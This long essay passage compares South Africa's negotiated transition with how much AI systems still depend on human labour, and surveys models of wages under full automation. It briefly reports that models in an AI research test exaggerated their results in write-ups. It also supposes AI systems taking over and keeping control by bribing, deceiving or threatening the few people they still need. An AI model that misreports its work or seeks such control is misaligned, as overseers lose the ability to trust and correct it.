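The talks deadlocked in May 1992, and the ANC responded with a campaign of strikes and marches to pressure the government, according to South African History Online. In a new agreement that September, recorded in the PA-X Peace Agreements Database, the government acknowledged all parties' right to peaceful mass action.

Slovo then proposed a compromise that shocked many of his supporters. The new constitution would have a "sunset clause" requiring parties to share power for a fixed number of years. White civil servants, soldiers and police officers would keep their jobs or receive compensation for leaving. Slovo told Carlin (1992), in *ANC radical softens his line*, that even a 70 percent majority would give the ANC office without control of the state, because the same officials would be at their desks the day after the election. The ANC had no civil service of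 its own to replace them (We the People SA, *The story of the Sunset Clause*). Slovo said the motive was "purely selfish" and not a concession to white feelings. Officials who felt sure of their pensions would have less reason to sabotage a new government.

Pallo Jordan, another senior ANC leader, objected that the movement would be "building its own funeral pyre" by leaving the old police and army in place. Slovo replied that waiting also had risks, because the economy was deteriorating and the ANC might be no stronger in two years.

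The ANC leadership adopted a plan based broadly on Slovo's, and the parties agreed on an interim constitution in November 1993. Any party with at least 5 percent of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim places in the cabinet. After the ANC won nearly 63 percent of the vote in April 1994, six National Party ministers joined Mandela's Government of National Unity and de Klerk became second deputy president, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Interim Constitution Accord*. The smaller parties were guaranteed a part in government but had no veto, because Slovo had insisted that a minority must not be able to paralyze the cabinet. The Independent reported that white civil servants would keep their jobs and pensions, and white farmers their land.

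### After the National Party left

Formal power-sharing was due to last until 1999, but the National Party left in mid-1996, after little more than two years. De Klerk announced the decision in May, a day after the assembly adopted a permanent constitution that did not guarantee minority parties seats in the cabinet.

White South Africans kept most of what they had wanted to protect. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) describes the wider settlement as a set of bargains. One, between the mostly white economic elite and the country's new leaders, combined protection of private property with measures to bring Black people into ownership and management. Ansari notes that few observers before 1994 would have predicted how little the ANC changed the capitalist economy once it took power. The new government opened the country further to foreign business.

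The constitution made property hard to seize, but that can't be the whole reason owners kept it. From 2004 to 2009 the ANC held more than two thirds of the seats in the National Assembly, enough to amend the property clause, but it didn't do so. It still needed investors, who could take their money abroad much as Kuwait's pearl merchants had sailed away with their boats. By then some ANC leaders also owned shares in large companies. Cyril Ramaphosa, who had led the miners' strike in 1987, became one of the country's richest businessmen before he became president in 2018. In 2025 he signed a law that allows the state to take land without compensation in limited cases.

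A kind of power-sharing returned in 2024, when the ANC won only 40 percent of the vote and formed a coalition that included the Democratic Alliance, the party most white voters support. This time the constitution did not require the ANC to share power, but the ANC needed the Democratic Alliance's seats in parliament.

South Africa also has many people whose labor the economy does not need. The official unemployment rate was above 30 percent in 2025, and most of the unemployed are Black. They have no work to withhold, but they can vote. Cox (2025) reports in *South Africa in History's Shadow* that Black people now receive old-age pensions at the level once reserved for whites, and that these pensions support many African households. The state has also improved housing and returned some land to people apartheid governments evicted, although millions still live in squatter settlements. The vote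 has brought the unemployed a modest income but has not given most of them jobs, and the government pays for that income largely from taxes on companies and on people who have work.

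## What AI systems still need from people in 2026

South Africa's mines depended on half a million Black miners. AI systems in 2026 also depend on many workers, most of them at companies that have never built an AI model. A model such as Claude or ChatGPT is a huge file of numbers. Using it takes chips to do the arithmetic, buildings to house the chips and electricity to run them. Making a better model takes more chips and researchers who know what to try with them.

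### From quartz to a data center

Chipmakers start with wafers, thin discs cut from a single crystal of silicon. To grow the crystal, a manufacturer melts purified silicon in a quartz crucible at more than 1,400°C, dips in a seed crystal and slowly pulls it up while turning it. Impurities in the crucible would leak into the silicon, so the quartz has to be extremely pure too, and each crucible works only once. The American Ceramic Society estimates that 70 to 90 percent of the quartz for these crucibles comes from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina.

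Workers there mine, crush, wash and sort the rock, then purify it with chemicals and heat. In *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, a US Geological Survey summary, Goodin (2026) counts two producers in the area. In April 2025 China announced deposits of more than 35 million tons, but early tests found 20 to 50 parts per million of impurities, compared with fewer than 10 in Spruce Pine quartz. Factories can also grow quartz, but that cost about $200 a kilogram in 2025, while the most expensive mined quartz sold for about $12.

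Five companies in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea make most of the world's silicon wafers. Computers control the furnaces that melt the silicon, but people load, inspect and repair them.

A lithography machine then prints circuit patterns on the wafer with light. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. ASML's technicians assemble it, take it apart for shipping and rebuild it at the customer's plant, where ASML's engineers help keep it running.

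Most of these machines go to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors and employs more than 80,000 people. Small vehicles on overhead rails usually carry the wafers, while workers adjust the machines, trace defects to their causes and repair what breaks.

A large data center needs thousands of electricians, pipefitters and other workers to build it, but at most a few hundred people to run it. Much of the operating staff's work is replacing failed parts. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Software restarted the job almost every time, but people still had to replace the broken hardware. Data centers also depend on the power grid, which needs plant operators, line crews and factory workers who wind large transformers mostly by hand.

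The AI industry also needs this chain to keep growing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, about three fifths of installed capacity is less than a year old.

### When AI could do without people

In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a test of when this dependence would end in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She defined self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, with their chips, power supply and robots, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power stations to keep running. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, make wafers, print chips and put up new buildings. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and more likely than not will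 exist within ten.

Her definition depends on what people have built as well as on how clever the AI is. An AI that could run a power station does not count if human crews still run every station, unless it could build and deploy enough robots before the power failed.

In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra described three thresholds that an industry would cross as it automates. It reaches adequacy when machines can produce at least some output without people. It reaches parity when taking away the AI systems would reduce output more than taking away the people. It reaches supremacy when taking away the people would raise output, because they hinder production more than they help. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner can only accept the computer's moves or make them worse.

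Farming is nowhere near adequacy, even though machines do most of the heavy work. Yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent without tractors and harvesters, and they would fall by 100 percent without people, because the machines would sit idle. The two losses add up to far more than 100 percent because people and machines make each other more productive. A machine can therefore multiply output and still depend completely on the person who drives it.

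The table uses invented numbers for each threshold. Its last column assumes that the machines bargain with humanity as a whole and that the two sides split the surplus equally, as the rulers and workers did in the bargain over 100 units.

| Stage | Together | Machines alone | People alone | People's share of the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming today | 100 | 0 | 8 | 54 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 3 | 8 | 52.5 |
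| Parity | 100 | 10 | 8 | 49 |
| Losing people costs 25 percent | 100 | 75 | 8 | 16.5 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 105 | 8 | no deal |

In this example, people would still have bargaining power at parity and could claim almost half. Their share falls mostly between parity and supremacy. The fourth row uses the threshold Cotra set earlier in 2026, which counts AI research as automated if firing all the leading company's technical staff would cause a slowdown of less than 25 percent. All these shares also assume that people withhold their work together and don't undercut one another.

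### Robot bodies

Cotra debated her forecast with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, which the magazine Asterisk published in 2026. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it will never happen.

Much of their disagreement concerns robots. Lee argues that today's humanoid robots can walk and dance but can't match the human hand, which is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Cotra suspects that software limits robots more than hardware does, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful, but if Lee is right, somebody first has to invent better hands.

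Lee also worries about wear. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut, whereas a robot with a weak elbow motor might go back to the factory every week. Even simpler machines have spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he wrote about small delivery robots that seemed ready to appear everywhere, but they still haven't, perhaps because of repairs and thin profits.

The number of robots working at any time depends heavily on how quickly they wear out. If manufacturers shipped 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled production every year, they would make about 51 million in 2036 and about 100 million over the whole period. At the end of 2036, nearly all of them would still be working if each lasted five years, but only about a million would be if each lasted a week.

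A starting figure of 50,000 humanoid robots is realistic. Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, according to the trade site HumanoidMegaHub. But most of the recent growth came from theme parks, shops and other public places. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes the founder of the robot company LinkerBot, who estimates that about 20,000 were installed in 2025 and that only a few thousand do real work. Agility Robotics, which listed on the Nasdaq in November at a value of $2.5 billion, had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of the year.

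The International Federation of Robotics, which counts more narrowly, puts 2025 sales of full-size humanoids at about 7,000 in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). It adds that most current uses are specialized, people often control the robots remotely, and the business case is weak, especially in industry. Larger orders are coming, though some are conditional. The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

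Ordinary industrial robots, most of them arms fixed to a factory floor, are far more common. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories had five million of them in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, 59 percent of those in China. The federation expects installations to grow about 7 percent a year from 2026, reaching 806,000 in 2029, while AI computing capacity is growing many times faster.

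Lee predicted this pattern. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job with cheap specialized machines and hire a person for the rest, because a worker who carries parts to a robot costs less than a robot that can walk. He also said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. Humanoid shipments in 2026 fit Cotra's forecast better than Lee's, but the robots' uses still fit his.

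AI systems might be able to become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might direct laboratory work that leads to self-copying microscopic machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks the technology could take decades to develop. They also disagree about how quickly a much greater intelligence could invent something radically new, which can't be resolved by looking at robot sales.

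### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which setting stops a fault on one particular machine, and much of that is not in any manual. An AI that had read every textbook might have just as much trouble restarting the plants.

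Cotra describes two ways AI systems could learn to do this work. AI companies could train them on it before anything went wrong, because automating it would be profitable. Or the systems might become good enough learners to figure it out by trial and error, doing it badly at first.

Lee questioned how profitable it would be to replace the workers. It would save their wages but wouldn't necessarily make a plant run faster, and he supposed that most of the routine work is already automated. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more plants, since TSMC can't expand fast enough to meet the demand for AI chips. Lee then suggested that the main obstacle to building them in America might be that Taiwanese know-how is hard to move there. That strengthens Cotra's case, because if a shortage of experienced people is holding back new plants, whoever captures their knowledge in software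 can sell many more chips.

So the engineers' position, like that of Germany's Jewish moneylenders, depends on a skill that others have a strong reason to copy. People may stay necessary for longer in less profitable parts of the chain, such as a small factory that makes one kind of valve. Cotra thinks nobody would bother to automate those jobs one at a time, but expects general-purpose robots to take them over eventually.

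### Research without researchers

Research is the part of the chain closest to Cotra's first threshold. In her post on the thresholds, she wrote that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, would probably get stuck within weeks if people stopped doing AI research, but that she would not be very surprised to learn they were already adequate. Companies have little reason to find out, because handing the work to merely adequate agents would slow them down enormously.

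*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments by comparing them with 24 human experts on eight research problems, such as selecting training data. Each expert or model decided what to try and what to conclude, while the same AI coding agent ran all the experiments, with up to 40 hours on one chip. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37, and at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

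People had already picked the problems and decided how to score the answers, and the researchers chose tasks that are easy to check. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test that left more of the work to the AI. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new training method, then compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by luck more likely, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were.

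Two newer models had probably been trained on text describing the published method, but they still fell short of its results. This gives some support to Lee's point about textbooks, because training on the method was not enough to carry it out, even in a task done entirely on computers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. Newer models may do better. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November, too late for any of these tests.

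AI is making human researchers much faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and employs Cotra, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

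If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the gain, removing the AI would cut the pace from 2.0 to about 1.2 times the old rate, a 40 percent loss. Parity would mean that losing every human researcher would reduce the pace by less than 40 percent. The METR study doesn't measure the loss from removing the researchers, and AI's contribution to work done with people doesn't show how well it would do alone.

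The share of decisions that people make doesn't show how much those decisions matter. According to The Decoder, Anthropic puts the human share of decisions about research direction in the single digits. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* says that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Both can be true, and those few decisions may keep the rest of the work from being wasted.

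Faster research may for now increase the need for people elsewhere. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI expects computing power to limit research more tightly as other bottlenecks ease. An automated laboratory that needs more chips still depends on TSMC's engineers for them.

### How few people would be enough

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, though nobody has counted them. She wants researchers to map the whole chain and track how the number falls. Epoch AI has begun something similar for AI research, rating more than sixty tasks from 0 to 5 for automation.

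Cotra and Lee agree that AI could run an economy by directing human workers long before robots could replace them. People would wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI would tell them what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before AI is fully self-sufficient, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra imagines that millions of robots might need only thousands of human helpers. Lee thinks the number would be far higher, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are so scattered. For example, one person has to be at a particular mine in Chile, and another has to crawl under a particular building to connect a cable.

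The number of people needed matters because a thousand people are much easier to bribe, deceive or threaten than ten million. Cotra also thinks AI systems might take over and stay in control while still needing people for important physical work. South Africa's mine owners similarly needed their workers for decades and used force to keep them in the mines.

AI instructions given through an earpiece could also weaken workers' bargaining power well before robots can do their jobs. An experienced technician is hard to replace, but if an AI could talk a beginner through the same repair, any healthy adult could do it. The AI would need as many workers as before, but it could replace each one as easily as employers in Kuwait replace cleaners.

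### Who could withhold what

AI systems don't yet bargain for their own supplies, so anyone who cuts off a supply today is bargaining with the companies that own the AI or with a government. The pressure this creates depends on how quickly the loss hurts them and who else it hurts.

In September 2024 Hurricane Helene stopped both quartz producers in Spruce Pine, which looks like an ideal chokepoint. The manufacturer Jabil reported that one of them was still confident of avoiding a supply disruption. Both restarted within weeks, and no general chip shortage followed. To cause one, a miners' strike would have to last much longer, while the miners went without pay. Even then, chipmakers could turn to artificial quartz, whose price would matter less in an emergency. The American government would also struggle to cut off particular buyers because it lacks the trade data to monitor exports or apply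 targeted controls, as Bring finds in *Silicon Security*.

Workers in chip plants would also struggle to put pressure on AI by striking. In July 2024, thousands of Samsung Electronics employees in South Korea began an indefinite strike. The company said production continued normally, and the strikers went back after about a month without a deal. Highly automated plants can run for a while with few people. A walkout by the engineers who fix the machines would do more damage, but it would also hurt everyone who needs chips for cars, phones or hospital equipment. Even then, AI would stop growing but could keep running for a long time on the chips already in data centers.

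A power cut would stop a data center once its backup generators ran out of fuel. But if line crews walked out across a region, homes and hospitals would lose power too. The technicians inside a data center could disrupt AI systems with much less harm to anyone else, but each site has few of them, and their employer could replace them.

AI researchers have shown that they can win by threatening to leave. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft unless he was reinstated. He was back within five days. The employees risked little because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and they could act together because they all worked for one company. As AI gets better at research, such threats will become less effective.

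Governments can withhold supplies on a larger scale. China refines nearly all the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips and power equipment. It banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban eleven months later. Such controls and limits on chip sales give a government leverage, but its citizens share that leverage only if they can influence the government.

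Most people don't work in this chain, so they can't walk out, but they can still affect it as customers, voters and neighbors. Residents of several American towns and counties have persuaded local officials to block data centers, giving up the tax revenue and construction jobs the centers would have brought. Their leverage came from the officials' power to refuse permits, and it would last only as long as builders needed permits.

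## Whether a fully automated economy would buy anything from humans

In 2026, the people who supply the AI industry could still hurt it by stopping work. Forecasts of when they will lose that power differ by decades. Suppose they have lost it, and machines can do every physical and mental task of production. Economics gives good reason to think that such an economy might still buy from people, because a buyer can gain from hiring someone who is worse than the buyer at everything. This doesn't show that the pay would cover the cost of food.

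### Trading with someone who is better at everything

Suppose one machine and one person can each make tools or cook meals.

| | Tools in an hour | Meals in an hour | Tools given up for each meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

The machine is better at both jobs, but it can't make tools while it is cooking. In the time it takes to cook one meal, the machine could make two tools, while the person could make only a quarter of a tool. Both gain if they trade a meal for anything between a quarter of a tool and two tools. At one tool per meal, the person cooks for an hour and trades the four meals for four tools, three more than he could have made himself. The machine would have needed 24 minutes to cook those meals. It can make eight tools in that time, so after giving the person four, it still gains four.

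Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in cooking because he gives up less to do it, even though the machine cooks two and a half times as fast. David Ricardo made the idea famous in 1817 with an example about trade between England and Portugal. The argument holds only because the machine's time is limited. If a second machine cost nothing, it would do the cooking and nobody would pay the person.

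### Noah Smith's case for well-paid work

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, used this idea to argue that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. AI needs computing power, which is always finite, and people do not use any. In an example from Smith's 2026 repost of the essay, a human doctor produces $200 of value in an hour's appointment. An AI doctor produces $1,000, but the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less, so the human gets the job.

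Technologists often reply that computing will become extremely cheap. Smith answers that cheap computing would make society richer, and that a richer society would find more valuable things to do with the computing, so there would always be a better use for the AI than seeing patients.

This answer is weak because its example holds the amount of computing fixed. If a unit of computing earns $2,000 an hour and costs $50 an hour to build and run, companies will build more until the last unit earns only about $50. An AI doctor then costs $50 an hour, and a human doctor who does a fifth as much can charge no more than $10. For Smith to be right, valuable new uses for computing would have to keep appearing faster than companies could build chips. That may well happen for years, but it is much harder to believe it would continue forever.

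Smith makes an exception for energy and land, which people also need. If companies could turn more energy directly into computing, AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or even food. Smith notes that markets had a similar effect in India in the late nineteenth century, when growing crops for export is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions.

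Smith doubts that energy is the main limit on computing, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little. But chip factories are expensive partly because they require human skill, so their cost could fall sharply if machines built them under full automation. In the repost, he says his argument supports laws to keep data centers from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

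### A wage that doesn't cover food

Comparative advantage guarantees that a person can earn something, but not that it will be enough to live on. An employer won't pay more for an hour of human work than a machine would cost to do the same work. Suppose the machine uses one kilowatt-hour of energy, plus chips and robot parts that at first cost $40. For each hour the person works, his food, housing and heating take land and energy worth 20 kilowatt-hours. The table uses these invented numbers to show what happens as machines get cheaper and then as energy gets scarcer.

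| Chips and robot parts | Price of a kilowatt-hour | Highest hourly wage | Cost of living per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $0.25 | $40.25 | $5 |
| $10 | $0.25 | $10.25 | $5 |
| $4 | $0.25 | $4.25 | $5 |
| $1 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $10 |
| $1 | $2.00 | $3.00 | $40 |

By the third row, cheaper machines alone have pushed the wage below the cost of living. After that, the growing number of machines drives up the price of energy and land. Between the last two rows, the wage doubles because machines have become more expensive to run, but the cost of living quadruples. Comparative advantage holds in every row, since the person always has something he is least bad at and an employer gains by hiring him at any wage below the limit.

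### Tasks that only people can do

So far, automation has generally raised wages. Suppose a hospital needs both a scan and an operation for each patient. If machines make scans nearly free, the hospital can treat more patients only by finding more surgeons, so surgeons' pay rises. A task that nobody can speed up limits everything that depends on it, so the people who can do it become more valuable. Once machines can perform operations too, the surgeons lose that advantage.

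In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model all work as small tasks that take different amounts of computing. Machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, and that level keeps rising. People can do any task. The tasks complement each other, as scans and operations do.

In this model, wages can collapse well before machines can do everything. Suppose there are eleven equally important tasks, and the economy has ten units of machinery and one unit of labor. When machines can do only five of the tasks, each of those gets two units of machinery, and the unit of labor is spread over the other six. When machines can do ten tasks, each of those gets one unit of machinery, and the last task gets the whole unit of labor. Labor is then no scarcer than machinery, so a unit of labor earns no more than a unit of machinery. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples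 with this ratio of machinery to labor, wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent by the time machines can do 91 percent.

They simulated four possible futures:

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, but never all of them | Grow about as fast as output, 2 percent a year |
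| Full automation in 20 years | Everything by year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Full automation in 5 years | Everything by year 5 | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks within a few years, then the hard ones slowly | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

In the scenarios with full automation, people eventually earn exactly what an equivalent amount of machinery earns. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, that wage is a little over a third of the starting wage, and it stays there while output grows by 18 percent a year. In the scenario where a burst of automation leaves some tasks that only people can do, wages later recover because companies build so many machines that those tasks become the bottleneck again.

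Companies can build more chips, robots and power stations, so none of these stays scarce for long, but they can't make more land or minerals. Korinek and Suh added a fixed resource of this kind to their model and gave it a tenth of total income. Even in their business-as-usual scenario, where there are always some tasks that machines can't do, wages then peaked after about ten years and human labor lost its scarcity value after 25. Automating research had the opposite effect, because better technology raised the value of everything, including human work. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to matter, but their model does not combine them.

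### Paid what a machine would cost

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models a more distant future, assuming that a finite amount of computing can do any kind of work and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Energy, food, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks. Crafts, hospitality and literature may be supplementary, because the economy could grow without more of them, even though people would miss them.

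Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, because growth would stall if any kind were left to people alone. If only people produced energy, for example, its supply would stay roughly fixed while everything else grew. The economy therefore uses computing to produce energy as well, instead of leaving people to specialize in it and trade, as Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage might suggest. People can still work in energy alongside the machines, or do supplementary work that isn't worth automating.

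The example with tools and meals works the same way. If there are a million machines for every person, people can't cook enough meals for everyone, so some of the machines have to cook. The price of a meal then rises to two tools, because a machine could make two tools in the time it takes to cook a meal. The person now earns eight tools an hour, twice as much as before and the same as a machine could make in 24 minutes. He can't hope for a better price, but his wage is now tied to the value of machine time, so an hour of his work buys a day's food only if 24 minutes of machine time does too.

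In Restrepo's model, human labor's share of total income falls toward zero. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, and that all computers together might eventually perform 10<sup>54</sup>. Even at the higher figure for the brain, eight billion people would supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total. The 10<sup>54</sup> estimate is highly speculative, but labor's share would become tiny long before computing reached it.

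Yet Restrepo finds that total wages would be no lower than they were before AI. In his proof, some workers move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they could earn more there than outside, they would already be there in an efficient economy. The result covers total wages, so many people could still earn less than before. It also fails if the zone needs land or energy, because its members would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo thinks this would do limited damage, partly because AI would help expand the supply. He adds that wages and income from land together would still rise, though that helps people who own land more than people who rent it.

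Even a comfortable wage would give people little leverage in this economy. Today human work multiplies what machines can do, so a strike by all workers would stop almost everything. In Restrepo's model, human work only adds to what machines produce. If wages made up 1 percent of output, a strike by all workers would reduce output by 1 percent. In the bargain over 100 units, the machines would still produce 99 without the workers.

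### When land and energy run short

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, estimates a 1 in 3 chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and a 2 in 3 chance that this will happen within 100. These are guesses, but they rest on a simple model in which output is Y = A × L<sup>a</sup> × K<sup>b</sup> × W<sup>c</sup>. A is technology, L is labor, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and the three exponents add up to 1. AI that can do any job counts as more labor, and the wage is what one more worker would add to output.

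If labor, capital and land all grew a thousandfold, the wage would stay the same, but land can't grow. If c is 0.1, the wage falls to half its original level when labor and capital grow a thousandfold, and to a quarter when they grow a millionfold. Doubling the level of technology would cancel the fall to half, so Barnett thinks wages could hold up or even rise for many years.

He doesn't expect technology to improve forever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AI workers to the same land would keep pushing wages down, as population growth did for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution. Back then, when wages fell below the cost of food, people died, workers became scarcer and wages recovered. If machines can replace the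 missing workers, wages can keep falling until they reach the cost of running a machine.

In all three models, full automation ties human wages to the cost of machines. The models differ on whether people could live on those wages, which depends mainly on whether technology improves faster than land and energy become scarce. Barnett's case that wages will fall too low to live on is weaker for the next hundred years than for the distant future, because he thinks technology is still far from its physical limits. He also stresses that people would not necessarily starve on such wages, because they may have income from property, governments or charity.

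### What happened to American horses

People who worry about wages often point to the working horse. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 (Olmstead and Rhode, *Reshaping the Landscape*, 2001) and had fallen 87 percent, to fewer than 3.4 million, by 1958 (Csorba, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, 1959). The number of horses off farms fell even faster, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

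A farm horse needed about three acres of cropland for its feed. In 1915 American farmers used 93 million acres to feed horses and mules, but by 1960 they used 5 million, and much of the difference went to growing food and fiber for people. Tractors hurt horses both by doing their work for less and by letting farmers put the horses' land to better use. AI could do the same to people if it made land and energy more valuable for running machines than for supporting people.

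Horses never lost their comparative advantage. In 1956 about a third of farms still used horses or mules, mostly for light jobs such as planting. But two thirds of those farms used them on fewer than ten days that year. That wasn't enough work to justify keeping 26 million animals. Between 1948 and 1958, about 40 percent of the horses and mules that left farms went to slaughter for animal food.

The comparison with horses fails in some important ways. People can bargain and learn another trade, many own homes, land or shares, and most adults can vote. Horses could do none of these things, and their owners decided how many to breed and how many to sell for meat. Smith expects governments to limit AI's use of energy, or tax its owners, before they let large numbers of people starve.

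But property and votes protect people only as long as someone enforces their rights, and neither makes human work more valuable. The fate of horses is therefore a better guide to future wages than to whether people would survive. Even the number of horses recovered somewhat once people wanted them for other reasons. The United States had about 5.3 million horses and similar animals in 1999, few of which were used for plowing.

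### Work that people want from people

Some work may keep its value because a human does it. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as priest, judge and lawmaker "nostalgic jobs," which society might reserve for people even when machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing under full automation. OpenAI's Sam Altman argues more broadly, in Mohseni's summary, that people have a lasting advantage over AI because people care about other people.

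Restrepo doubts that the preference is strong enough. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch." Korinek and Suh also expect pressure to automate some of these jobs, because it would be hard to defend leaving cases to biased human judges if AI judges were clearly fairer. Reserving work for people can also greatly reduce output. In a version of their 20-year scenario, a government starts holding back automation in year 14. Wages keep growing, and little output is lost at first, but eventually the economy produces only a small fraction of what it could have.

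Whether AI would need humans depends partly on who wants to buy human work, and the people who want a human priest or singer are other people. Villagers could keep each other employed with haircuts, sermons and concerts, but if an AI economy owned the power stations, they would still need something to exchange for electricity. A preference for human work would help them only if the AI, or whoever owns it, shared that preference. An AI with its own goals might have no use for a human judge.

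Another reply is that technology has always created new jobs. Smith points out that nobody worked in digital media marketing in 1950, and that the median American earned about 50 percent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. Mohseni notes that AI's dependence on people need not end if new tasks for them keep appearing. Korinek and Suh object that new jobs mostly combine old tasks in new ways. For example, someone who writes instructions for an AI system decides what to ask for, types the request, reads the answer and decides whether to try again, and people could do all of those things long before AI. A machine that could do every basic task could do such jobs as soon as they appeared. Past job creation can't settle this, because no earlier machine could do more than a small part of human work.

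### Why people don't trade with ants

The researcher Katja Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. Grace is responding to skeptics, who often say that superintelligent AI would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. Ants could be very useful for cleaning the insides of pipes, keeping other insects off crops or carrying glue to a crack too small for a hand. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants would eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5. AI systems can talk to people, so communication wouldn't be an obstacle to trade with us.

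The strong can have reason to trade with the weak. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading Restrepo's model as a formal version of this point, because even superintelligent AI would have to choose how to use its limited computing power.

But ants would also have to be cheaper than anything else that could do the job. If someone built a pipe-cleaning robot that cost $1 a day, the ants could charge no more than $1 a day, even if they could talk and agree to a deal. Ants can also do some things that people can't, whereas under full automation there is nothing that only people can do. Grace accepts that humans may at some point be less useful to AI than ants could be to us.

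### Soldiers, taxpayers and customers

Groups have also gained power by serving as soldiers and paying taxes. Restrepo includes national defense and policing in his examples of bottleneck work, so his model predicts that machines would eventually do both. Rome's senate had to listen when its soldiers camped on a hill because it had no other army, but a government with enough reliable combat robots would have an alternative. It might still keep people in command by law or out of distrust, and those few officers could refuse an order. But the army would no longer need large numbers of ordinary people, the group that gained the vote in wartime.

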